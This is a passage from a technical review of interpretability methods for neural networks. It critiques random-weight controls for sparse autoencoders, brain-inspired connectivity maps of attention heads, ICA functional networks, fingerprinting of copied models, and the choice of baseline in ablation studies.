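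Explanation scores depend on when a latent is active, and the encoder can still learn this under both decoder restrictions. Freezing the encoder is therefore the stricter test of interpretability, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

Their experiment with artificial data avoids these ambiguities because the true features are known. Three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, largely the most frequent ones. The fourth type, similar to the one Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well even when most of its directions are wrong.

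Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP, the vision model in the noise experiments. They judged the latents only by looking at example images. Some trained latents showed clearer concepts at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

### How far the criticism reaches

One reply is that a random transformer does compute something, and an SAE may describe it correctly. If a random network preserves the identity of "tasks" through 24 layers, a latent for "tasks" accurately describes its activations. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. It would still be a mistake to present the latent as evidence of a learned concept.

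They also stress that similar average scores don't mean the SAEs found the same things. Token entropy is one measure that separates the models, and Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, found another that concerns computation. They trained one SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, then measured how much each active output latent changes with each active input latent:

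$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial s^{\text{in}}_j}$$

With 32 latents active on each side, there are 1,024 such derivatives per token. If most are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents. Penalising large derivatives during SAE training reduced their number far more in trained Pythia models than in re-randomised ones. The trained models had fewer large derivatives even without the penalty.

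This is promising because explanation scores were about the same with and without the penalty, so the derivatives measure something those scores don't. But Farnik and colleagues counted derivatives above fixed thresholds. If random weights make all the derivatives larger, the random network will look less sparse even if its pattern of connections is the same. Dividing the derivatives by their typical size before counting would prevent this.

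In other work cited by Heap and colleagues, explanation scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers (Bricken and colleagues, 2023). The wider gap between trained and random models at the smallest Pythia sizes fits that result. Larger Pythia models also had larger SAEs, so either the larger dictionary or the larger model could explain why the gap narrows.

Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They point out that a rare word often has a specific meaning, while a useful chess concept needn't be rare. A list of moves also doesn't give the position of every piece, so a network has to compute it. Concepts that no single token reveals are therefore better tests of learning than concepts a network can copy from its input.

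### Choosing a randomization scheme

On several measures, re-randomized Pythia models were closer to the trained models than models with their initial weights were, especially in the total strength of active latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and re-randomizing keeps the trained size.

The scale of the random weights matters more in a transformer than in a simple image network because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1 and 32 blocks each add a random vector of length 0.1. The sum of these vectors has length about 0.57, and the final activation still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the embedding. If each block adds a vector of length 1 instead, the similarity falls to 0.17. The token's original direction is therefore far easier to find in the first network,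 even though both networks have equally random weights.

| Scheme | What it keeps | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The model's actual starting point | Whether training changed the result |
| New values with matched mean and variance | Overall size of each weight matrix | Whether the arrangement of the weights matters, beyond their size |
| Permuted weights | Every individual value in a matrix | The same, when a few extreme values could matter |
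| Matched values with trained embeddings | The above sizes, plus learned token vectors | Whether the blocks add to the embeddings |

A Gaussian matrix with the same mean and variance as a trained matrix can still scale activations differently. The trained matrix may stretch a few directions strongly and shrink the rest, while the Gaussian matrix spreads its effect more evenly. Researchers should therefore compare the lengths of the activations at each layer as well as the weights.

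Studies of saliency maps also differ on how much the randomization scheme matters. Adebayo and colleagues got identical results with normal and uniform random weights, while *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results depend on the randomization technique. If initial and size-matched weights lead to different results, the researcher should report both. A difference between the trained and randomized networks may reflect weight size if it appears only with the initial weights, but size is a less likely explanation if the difference appears with both.

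Each scheme also needs several random draws. Heap and colleagues report variation over five seeds, but only for the smallest Pythia model.

A researcher who claims that SAE training recovered concepts the model learned should compare the SAE with two controls, an SAE trained on a random model and a partly random SAE trained on the original model, using the same layer and measures. Heap and colleagues ran the first control, and Korznikov and colleagues ran the second. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so training three partly random SAEs and one SAE on a random model would add about two days per layer.

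## Apply resting-state methods to attention heads and units

Neuroscientists study the resting brain to learn how its regions are organized without choosing a task. Some interpretability researchers want the same overview of a transformer, but a transformer has no resting state, so they need a substitute. One option is to run the network on varied texts and look for parts that are active together. Another is to calculate attention from positions and weights alone.

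### Two maps of the attention heads

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues treat each attention head as a brain region and make two maps of the connections between heads.

The structural map uses only the weights. It measures how strongly the output of an earlier head $A$ could affect a later head $B$, which reads the residual stream through its queries, its keys and its values:

$$\lVert (W_{OV}^A)^\top M^B \rVert_F, \qquad \lVert M^B\, W_{OV}^A \rVert_F, \qquad \lVert W_{OV}^B\, W_{OV}^A \rVert_F$$

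As before, $W_{OV}$ determines what a head copies and $M$ combines its query and key weights. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The total connection strength is the sum of the three terms. It is large if $A$ writes in directions that $B$ reads, but also if the weights themselves are large. It doesn't show whether the model uses the connection on any text.

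The functional map is based on the heads' activity. At each token $t$, head $i$ adds a vector $o_i(t)$ to the residual stream, and the researchers record only its length, $x_i(t) = \lVert o_i(t) \rVert$. The functional connectivity of two heads is the correlation between the lengths of their vectors over the whole corpus. Because this measure ignores direction, two heads that always add exactly opposite vectors have a correlation of 1.

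All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which can make their activity similar. To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues regress out the length of the residual stream at each token and correlate what remains. They compare this step to global-signal regression and use the resulting correlations as their main measure.

The regression removes only a small part of what the heads share, because it uses one number per token, the length of the residual stream vector, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Suppose 20% of the variance in two heads' signals comes from this length, 40% from other properties of the token that both heads respond to, and 40% from each head alone. The regression would lower their correlation only from 0.6 to 0.5. The paper's notation also suggests that the length is measured before the first layer, where the stream contains nothing about the surrounding text.

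Li and colleagues then set negative correlations to zero, partly because global-signal regression can create artificial ones. But that artifact arises when the regressor is the average of the signals themselves. Their regressor isn't, so some of the discarded correlations may have been real.

### Communities and null models

To find groups of heads, the researchers use the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the grouping with the highest modularity:

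$$Q(\gamma) = \sum_c \left[ \frac{w_c}{S} - \gamma \left( \frac{K_c}{S} \right)^2 \right]$$

$S$ is the sum of every head's correlations with all other heads. $K_c$ is the part of that sum from heads in community $c$, and $w_c$ is the part of $K_c$ from correlations within the community. Modularity is high when heads correlate more within communities than their totals would predict, and a larger $\gamma$ favors smaller communities. Li and colleagues tried 16 values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2 and kept the grouping with the highest score.

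Raising $\gamma$ lowers the score of any grouping, so this rule should always select the smallest value. At $\gamma = 0.5$, putting every head into a single community scores 0.5. The paper reports modularities of 0.176 for the trained GPT-2 and 0.008 for a random one, so these presumably come from a different $\gamma$. A safer rule would compare each score with the scores of null networks at the same $\gamma$.

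The paper defines four null models, each with 10,000 random versions:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-randomized activity | How slowly each head's activity varies | All correlation between heads |
| Rewired functional map | Number of connections of each head | Communities |
| Heads shuffled within each layer | All structural connection strengths | Which head has which connections |
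| Shuffled circuit labels | Communities, number of heads with each label | The link between communities and labels |

The paper's reported p-values come from shuffled labels, and it gives no figures for the phase-randomized or rewired versions. Rewiring may not work well here because it can only create connections that don't exist yet, and few of those are left when most pairs of heads have a positive correlation. Chen and colleagues had this problem with brain networks and kept only the strongest half of the connections before rewiring.

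### Testing the maps on known structure

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers. In each layer, the heads are in groups of four that share key and value weights, but each head has its own query weights. Li and colleagues predicted, before collecting any data from this model, that both maps would show these groups.

The structural and functional results both followed the groups. The structural result is partly automatic, because heads with the same key weights have almost identical incoming connections through their keys, and the same is true for values. The functional result is less obvious. On about 50,000 tokens, the average size of the correlation between heads was 0.360 within a group and 0.176 between groups in the same layer. The communities also followed the groups, with an average of 79.5% of a group's heads in the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling.

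The method recovers wiring that the researchers already knew about, which is a good check of it. But the groups are part of the architecture, and four heads that copy from the same value vectors will tend to produce outputs of similar length with any weights. The researchers ran a random-weight control on GPT-2 but not on Llama, so it is unclear whether training strengthens or weakens the grouping.

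Li and colleagues compared the communities in GPT-2 Small with a circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The circuit's 26 heads help the model complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues had sorted the heads into seven classes by changing activations and observing the effect on the answer. Li and colleagues found their communities without using this task, by running the model once on 100,000 tokens of mixed text. They then scored the communities in two ways. *Purity* is the share of the 26 heads that are in the most common community for their class. *Mutual information*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how much a head's community reveals about its class.

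| | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, output lengths | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Trained, after regression | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained, shuffled labels (average) | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The last row is the better baseline for the size of the effect. Even meaningless labels give a mutual information of 0.17, because 26 heads in seven classes will match any set of communities to some extent. The trained network's gain is therefore 0.20 to 0.24, rather than the 0.32 to 0.36 obtained by comparing it with the random-weight row. Purity places 21 or 22 of the 26 heads correctly, compared with about 17 by chance. All four results are significant, with p-values between 0.0003 and 0.006.

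The random network's low mutual information may partly reflect the number and size of its communities, which affect the value expected by chance. Purity also depends on these. If a single community contained every head, purity would be at its maximum of 1 and mutual information would be 0.

### Layer depth as a simpler explanation

Shuffling the labels among all 26 heads also destroys the link between a head's class and its layer, which is strong in this circuit. Suppose a researcher divides GPT-2's 12 layers into three equal blocks without using the activity. In the published circuit, the first block contains all three duplicate-token heads and one of the two previous-token heads. The second contains the other previous-token head, all four induction heads and two of the four "S-inhibition" heads. The third contains the other two S-inhibition heads and all 13 heads of the remaining three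 classes.

These blocks have a purity of 0.88 and a mutual information of 0.57, both higher than the functional communities' scores. The communities may therefore match the circuit only because heads in nearby layers tend to be active on the same tokens. To test whether the communities reflect more than depth, researchers could compare them with simple blocks like these, or shuffle labels only among heads in the same or neighboring layers. That shuffle would move few labels here, so a circuit whose classes are spread across more layers would make a better test.

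The random-weight control still shows that the communities depend on training, although one random network is a small sample. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used the same measure, output length, while models generated text. They found a pattern across layers that was absent at the earliest checkpoints of Pythia-1B and emerged during training, so output lengths can carry learned structure.

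Two other differences between the trained and random GPT-2 are harder to interpret. The largest structural connection was about 100,000 times stronger in the trained model. But the query and key terms each multiply four weight matrices, so matrices 18 times larger would be enough to produce that ratio. A random network with matched weight sizes would control for this. Modularity was also low in the random network, but its heads could still have been strongly correlated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.9, there would be no communities to find, and modularity would be close to zero.

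Li and colleagues also compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. In each model, they correlated the structural and functional maps across all pairs of an earlier and a later head. The correlation was about zero over the whole network in both models (−0.03 and 0.00). It was 0.20 within the middle and last thirds of GPT-2, while in Pythia it was 0.40 within the first third and −0.07 within the last. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models were trained.

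There may be a simpler cause. The paper describes the corpus as a fixed list of token numbers from GPT-2's tokenizer and says both models received the same corpus, but Pythia's tokenizer numbers tokens differently. If Pythia received the same numbers, its input was scrambled text. If the researchers retokenized the text for Pythia, the two models received different tokens.

### A corpus is not rest

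Recording a model on Li and colleagues' corpus is more like scanning a person who is listening to 97 unrelated excerpts in a row than like the resting-state scan they compare it to. All correlation in the recording is signal correlation, so the functional map depends on the text as well as the weights.

A simplified model shows how. Suppose the signal of head $i$ is a weighted sum of properties of the text, with weights $a_i$. Then

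$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = a_i^\top\, \Sigma_D\, a_j$$

where $\Sigma_D$ contains the covariances of those properties in corpus $D$. If one head responds only to indentation and another only to semicolons, they have no weights in common. They will still correlate in a corpus that includes computer code, because indentation and semicolons occur in the same documents. In a corpus of novels, the correlation could disappear. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this dependence into its definition by calculating a separate correlation matrix for each text the model reads.

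Correlations between heads in the same layer can only come from shared input. A layer's output goes only to later layers, so within a single pass no head can affect another in its own layer. These same-layer correlations are the strongest part of the functional map, and the 0.360 and 0.176 in Llama are both averages of them. They measure how similarly two heads respond to the same stream, so they aren't evidence that the heads communicate.

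How heads in different layers affect each other depends on the context. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models statements about which points in a small graph were connected. They instructed the models to determine either whether there was a path from A through B to C or whether A was directly connected to C. They changed one head's output by a fixed amount and measured how later heads responded.

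In Falcon-H1-1.5B, with the same statements and weights, the first head's effect on the second was −0.0145 under the path instruction and +0.001 under the other. The first head's effect on a third head more than doubled, from 0.011 to 0.024. Changing the instruction also changed the pattern of influence in four other models. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, editing an early activation without changing the prompt switched the task and shifted the influence between components toward the other task's pattern.

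The experiment covers only three selected heads and one later point in each model, and it measures influence rather than correlation. But it shows that a single map for a mixed corpus can average quite different interactions into a value that describes neither task. For example, −0.0145 and +0.001 average to about −0.007.

### The missing runs

Phase randomization can't show whether a correlation between heads is intrinsic, because it destroys all coupling between them, including coupling caused by the shared input text. If the real correlations are stronger than the phase-randomized ones, the heads are coupled, but the input could be the cause.

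The easiest improvement doesn't require running the model again. The researcher averages each head's signal over all occurrences of the same token, such as every comma, and subtracts that average from each occurrence. Any remaining correlation between heads must come from the context, including the token's position, rather than from the heads' average responses to different tokens.

Leaving out the first token of each excerpt would also help. The GPT-2 recording contains 97 full excerpts of 1,024 tokens, so first tokens make up only 0.1% of it. But if the lengths of two heads' outputs at those tokens were 30 standard deviations from their usual values, the heads would correlate at about 0.47 even if they were unrelated everywhere else.

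Four more runs would show what the functional map depends on:

| Run | What the heads still share | What it means if the map stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens shuffled within each excerpt | The excerpt's tokens, positions | Word order isn't necessary |
| Tokens drawn by frequency | Common tokens, positions | Topic isn't necessary either |
| Uniformly random tokens | Individual tokens, positions | The statistics of text aren't necessary |
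| Two separately trained models on the same text | The text | The two heads needn't be in the same network |

A map that persisted under uniformly random tokens would be intrinsic in either the learned or the architectural sense, and testing the network with random weights could then distinguish the two. But random tokens don't remove shared input, because both heads still read the same ones. Only an intervention on one head, as in Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment, shows whether that head affects the other.

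In the last run, the researcher adapts inter-subject correlation to two models trained from different random seeds. The researcher matches heads between the models on half the corpus, then uses the other half to correlate head $i$ in the first model with the second model's match for head $j$. Signals can't pass between the models, so any correlation comes from the shared text and similar training.

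Imperfect matches between heads lower the correlation between models. Suppose heads $i$ and $j$ have a correlation of 0.36 within the first model, and head $j$ has a correlation of 0.8 with its match in the second. If the match's remaining activity is unrelated to head $i$, the correlation between head $i$ and the match should be about 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.29, even if shared text fully explains the correlation between heads $i$ and $j$. A much lower value would suggest that something specific to the first model contributes, such as communication between the two heads.

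### Attention without any text

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing a corpus by not using one. For each attention head, they calculate the attention that position information alone would produce:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left( \frac{(P W_Q)(P W_K)^\top + R}{\sqrt{d_h}} \right)$$

Each row of $P$ is the vector for one position, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key weights, and $d_h$ is the length of each query vector. $R$ contains any learned biases for relative position and is zero in models without them. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Chen and colleagues use 50 positions for language models and 197 for vision models.

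They treat the result as a graph in which attention connects positions. They rescale the connections to run from about 0 to 1, average the two directions of each connection, and describe the graph with five numbers, such as its modularity and average shortest path. They do the same for seven networks from resting-state fMRI scans of 1,042 people, then measure how similar each head is to each brain network. The paper covers 62,480 heads from 151 models.

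The graphs are intrinsic in the constant sense, since the formula uses no input. But they are exact only for the first layer, and only if one ignores the normalization before attention. The formula gives every layer the original position vectors, while later layers actually receive a residual stream that earlier layers have changed. The position parts that Song and Zhong measured by averaging over texts would more closely match what later layers receive. As written, the formula also lets a language model's heads attend to later positions, which models such as GPT-2 never do.

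Models with rotary encoding have no position vectors to put into $P$, so Chen and colleagues take them from GPT-2 or a vision transformer, interpolate them to the right number of entries, and rescale them to about the same spread as the model's query and key weights. This is a rough substitute because the order of the entries in GPT-2's vectors is arbitrary. The fifth entry has no particular relation to the fifth entry in another model, and a value halfway between two neighboring entries has no clear meaning.

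The rescaling may cause a bigger problem. Suppose the weights and the borrowed vectors both have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the vectors have 4,096 entries. If all these numbers were independent, the attention scores would have a standard deviation of only

$$4096 \times 0.02^4 \approx 0.0007$$

The softmax would then give all 50 positions almost the same attention weight. The later rescaling stretches the tiny differences between these weights to the full range from 0 to 1, so nearly uniform attention would look like a graph with strong and weak connections. Trained weights aren't independent, so the real scores may be larger. Researchers should check how far the attention weights are from uniform before rescaling them.

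### Stable result or insensitive measure

Chen and colleagues tested whether their choice of substitute matters in two Qwen models by replacing the borrowed vectors with sine waves, a shuffled version and Gaussian noise. They also tried the model's actual attention, averaged over random inputs. For each version, the seven similarities to brain networks were highly consistent with the original ones. They conclude that the learned weights, not the choice of vectors, produce the brain-like patterns.

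The result could also mean that the measure barely responds to its input. Gaussian vectors contain no information about which positions are close together. If they produce the same result as real position vectors, that result doesn't depend on how the model represents position. It could still come from the learned weights, or from the rescaling, the averaging of the two directions or the five graph measures.

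The comparison itself is lenient as well. It uses cosine similarity, which is high for almost any two lists of large positive numbers. For example, the lists

$$(0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.9) \quad \text{and} \quad (0.6,\ 0.9,\ 0.7,\ 0.9,\ 0.6,\ 0.9,\ 0.7)$$

have a cosine similarity of 0.97, although the brain networks that score highest in one score lowest in the other. Subtracting each list's average first would reveal the disagreement.

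Some evidence suggests that the measure responds to training, at least in vision models with their own position vectors. Chen and colleagues found that 78.5% of heads matched one of the brain networks in a standard vision transformer, compared with about 89% in versions trained with one method of altering the images and 47.9% in a version trained with another. These models have similar architectures, so the weights or position vectors must account for much of the difference. The evidence is weaker for language models with rotary encoding. Eight model families ended up in nearly the same region of the paper's similarity space, but an insensitive measure would also produce that result.

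A random-weight control would separate the explanations, but the main text doesn't report one. The paper's null tests randomize the brain networks or compare each attention graph with random graphs of the same size and density. They show that the similarity goes beyond simple properties of the graphs, but not that it depends on what the model learned. Neighboring positions usually have similar vectors, so even random weights would give them similar attention, and the resulting graph could have brain-like clusters. The control would take little compute, because the method only multiplies matrices and never runs the model. If Qwen with random weights of the same size had the same seven similarities, the stability would come from the procedure.

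### Functional networks from component analysis

Other studies look for groups of units rather than heads. An early example, *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), matched groups of units to fMRI recordings of people listening to a story, so it studied responses to a stimulus by design. Later work uses *independent component analysis* (ICA), a standard method for finding networks in resting-state scans. ICA describes the recorded activity as a weighted sum of a few source signals that are as independent as possible. The units with the largest weights on a source form a functional network.

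Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether such networks recur across texts, using news, encyclopedia articles, math problems and computer code. They found ten template networks in a combined recording of 100 texts, then analyzed 100 further texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of all the units that appeared in either one, so networks of equal size had to share more than a third of their units.

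Over the four kinds of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Recurrence also varied between templates. In Qwen, one template had between 55 and 73 matches for each kind of text, while another had 59 for code and one for everything else. The networks in GPT-2 are therefore fairly stable, but there is almost no evidence of stable networks in the largest model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks and short texts are no longer enough. That is plausible, but they would need longer recordings with more networks to show it.

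A network could also recur only because ICA groups the few units with massive activations together every time, even if the rest of the activity had nothing in common. Repeating the count without the first token, or without the most extreme units, would show how much of the recurrence those units explain.

The researchers also zeroed the units in all ten networks, which make up less than 2% of all units. GPT-2's accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 86% to 56%, while zeroing a random 15% of the units left it at 85%. The chosen units matter, but random units are a weak comparison because most of them are probably much less active. Zeroing an equal number of highly active units outside the networks would test whether membership in a network matters.

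In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), Liu, Ning and colleagues acknowledge that a unit's membership in a network can change with the texts. To find units they could safely remove from a model, they divided 3,200 texts into groups of 40, extracted 128 networks per layer from each group, and kept every unit that appeared in any of these networks. This is sensible for compressing a model, but a unit that appears in the networks from only one of the 80 groups is not part of a constant network.

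### Fingerprints that survive random tokens

In *FNF* ("functional network fingerprint"), Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use functional networks to detect whether someone copied a model. They run two models on the same ten texts, extract 64 networks from each, and average the activity of each network's units at every token. They correlate every network in one model with every network in the other. The fingerprint score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations, averaged over the texts.

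Llama 2 7B scored 0.95 against its chat version. Llemma, a math model made by training a version of Llama 2 on another 700 billion tokens, scored 0.83 against the chat version. Amber and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but were trained separately, scored 0.30 and 0.21. The high scores therefore come from shared weights rather than architecture alone.

When the researchers used random tokens, the chat version of Llama 2 and Llemma scored 0.74, compared with 0.87 on encyclopedia articles. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on meaningful text, which makes it intrinsic in the learned sense. It could still be input-driven, because both models read the same random tokens and inherited similar responses to them. Activity that changes with position would also produce agreement. To separate these effects, a researcher could give the two models different random texts of the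 same length, which keeps the positions but removes the shared tokens.

A high score on two kinds of input doesn't show that the same networks were active on both. The best-matching pair on random tokens could contain entirely different units from the best-matching pair on articles. A direct test would be to identify the networks on articles, keep their units fixed, and check whether those units are still active together on random tokens.

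Signals can't pass between two separately trained models, so the scores of 0.21 and 0.30 for unrelated models give a rough idea of how much agreement the same text and similar training can produce. They probably overstate typical agreement, because the score is the highest of thousands of correlations. The score for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, which are also unrelated, rose from 0.20 with 10 networks per model to 0.38 with 64. To measure this inflation, a researcher could correlate one model's activity on each text with the other model's activity on a different text of the same length, and record the highest correlation each time. A real match should score well above those maxima.

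## Choose the baseline for ablation, patching and attribution

Researchers can also intervene on a network by changing one part and measuring the effect on the output. Every intervention compares the normal network with one in which something is absent, so the researcher must define "absent". That definition determines whether a component's constant activity counts as part of its contribution, but *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave it implicit.

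### One component, six ablations

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else. Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and a linear readout adds this output to a score. The table shows how much the score changes under six common kinds of ablation.

| Ablation | What replaces the output | Average size of the change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
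| Zero | 0 | 10 | 101 |
| Mean | The average output, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Modal ("peak") | The most common output, here a tie between 9 and 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Resample | The output on another input, drawn at random | 1 | 2 |
| Noise | The normal output plus random noise (standard deviation 3) | 2.4 | 9 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage, 10 for squared error | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation lowers the score by 10 points on average, which is the drop an engineer should expect from deleting the component. It doesn't show that the component separates inputs by 10 points. Mean ablation moves the score up or down by 1 point, which indicates how much the component's response to the input matters. The difference between the two results comes from the constant part of the component's output.

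The signed changes under mean ablation are +1 and −1, so they average to zero. This always happens with a linear readout, however much the component varies. Researchers should therefore average the size of the changes or measure the model's accuracy.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) likewise notes that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper still used zero ablation, partly for the practical reason that the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. That weak separation could also mean that the groups differed mainly in their average output.

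Mean ablation needs a reference distribution, ideally one with the same template and token positions as the test inputs. An average over all positions can be badly wrong for most of them, for example when massive activations at the first token skew it.

### Missing information and misleading information

Zeroing a component can also do damage unrelated to lost information. Suppose a later unit is active whenever the component's output is above 5, and the output is above 5 on every real input. The unit is then always active, so it carries no information about which input the network received. Zeroing the component still switches the unit off, which may disrupt everything that depends on it.

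Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the effect of a misleading replacement *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the normal prediction, $M_a(x)$ is the prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, draws a different value each time, so its loss is an average over the losses of many constants, none of which is below the minimum. In practice, the researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

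They tested this on GPT-2 Small with the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. They define the extra loss under the older methods as spoofing, which therefore made up most of the damage those methods measured.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looked better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, automatic searches found circuits with fewer connections and about 85% lower loss than it. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. The manual circuit may have looked poor under the other methods mainly because the replacement values outside it were disruptive.

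The trained constants contain no information about the individual input, but they can contain information about the task. This matters little when ablating a single component, but a circuit test ablates most of the network, and hundreds of trained constants might account for some of the performance attributed to the circuit. In another of Li and Janson's tasks, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt, as in "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18". Constants that raise the scores of all large two-digit numbers would help on this task. Testing random circuits of the same size, each with its own trained constants, would show how much the constants contribute.

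*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also includes trained constants and stops training them when the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. This prevents the constants from fitting particular examples, but they can still fit the task.

### Using the most common value

A component's mean output, like an averaged attention pattern, can be one it never produces. If a unit outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1 and its most common value is 0. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed that this most common value is the unit's default when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Their method, peak ablation, sorts a unit's activations into narrow bins and sets the unit to the midpoint of the fullest bin.

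The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four models with a randomly chosen half of the units inside their attention heads ablated. RoBERTa predicts missing words, the vision transformer labels images, and the other two predict the next token.

| Model | Normal | Peak | Mean | Zero | Activations from random tokens or pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
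| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 26.1 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| Vision transformer | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but not by much. Most of these units have activations centered on zero, so the peak, the mean and zero are nearly the same value. With 90% of the units ablated, however, RoBERTa's accuracy was lower under peak ablation (6.4%) than under zero ablation (11.2%).

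When resampling, researchers usually take the replacement activations from another real input. The last column takes them from random tokens, which can produce activations unlike any the model produces on normal text, so it is not a fair test of resampling.

### When the choice changes the conclusion

Zero and mean ablation should agree when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units that respond to grammar and compared how much accuracy fell under each method. In five models with average activations near zero, the two methods' results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Results from GPT-2, long the standard model for this kind of research, may therefore depend more than usual on the baseline.

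The choice of baseline also matters less when the effect is large. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for math problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with 6% after zeroing five random heads. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the responsible heads completely restored ordinary addition, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or specific to each problem.

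Smaller effects vary more with the choice of baseline. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with means, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every baseline, so a better experimental design can matter more than the choice of baseline.

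Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, checked one of their results with two more baselines. They extracted circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, separately for rare and common tokens. Some connections appeared in the circuit for only one frequency range. With resampling, these connections helped slightly more in their own range than in others, and the difference was significant in every model. The difference almost vanished with zero ablation and wasn't significant with mean ablation. They conclude that resampling probably created the difference.

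Their numbers don't support this very well. Zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, where no connection could help much. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was more than twice as large as with resampling. In Pythia-1B, for example, the accuracy advantage was 0.069 with mean ablation and 0.028 with resampling. The lack of significance may only mean that the test had too little data.

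A circuit can also pass a test with one baseline and fail with another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validated its circuits with mean ablation and reports that a resampling test was much harder to pass. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that eight components were enough to produce a GPT-2-style model's next token when zeros replaced all the others at that position. Eight random components were not enough on any of 115 predictions. The circuit might need more than eight components under mean ablation, because the others would keep pushing the output toward typical predictions.

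### How far each ablation pushes a component

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on a single scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. If $m$ is the midpoint between a component's two activations, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

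$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives each prompt the other's activation.

For the component that outputs 9 or 11, zero ablation gives a dose of $2(10 - 0)/(9 - 11) = -10$ on the prompt where it outputs 11, which is far past a complete swap. On the prompt where it outputs 9, the dose is +10, which exaggerates that prompt's own signal tenfold. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but not for every pair. If another pair has activations of 10.4 and 10.2, replacing 10.4 with the overall mean of 10 gives a dose of −3.

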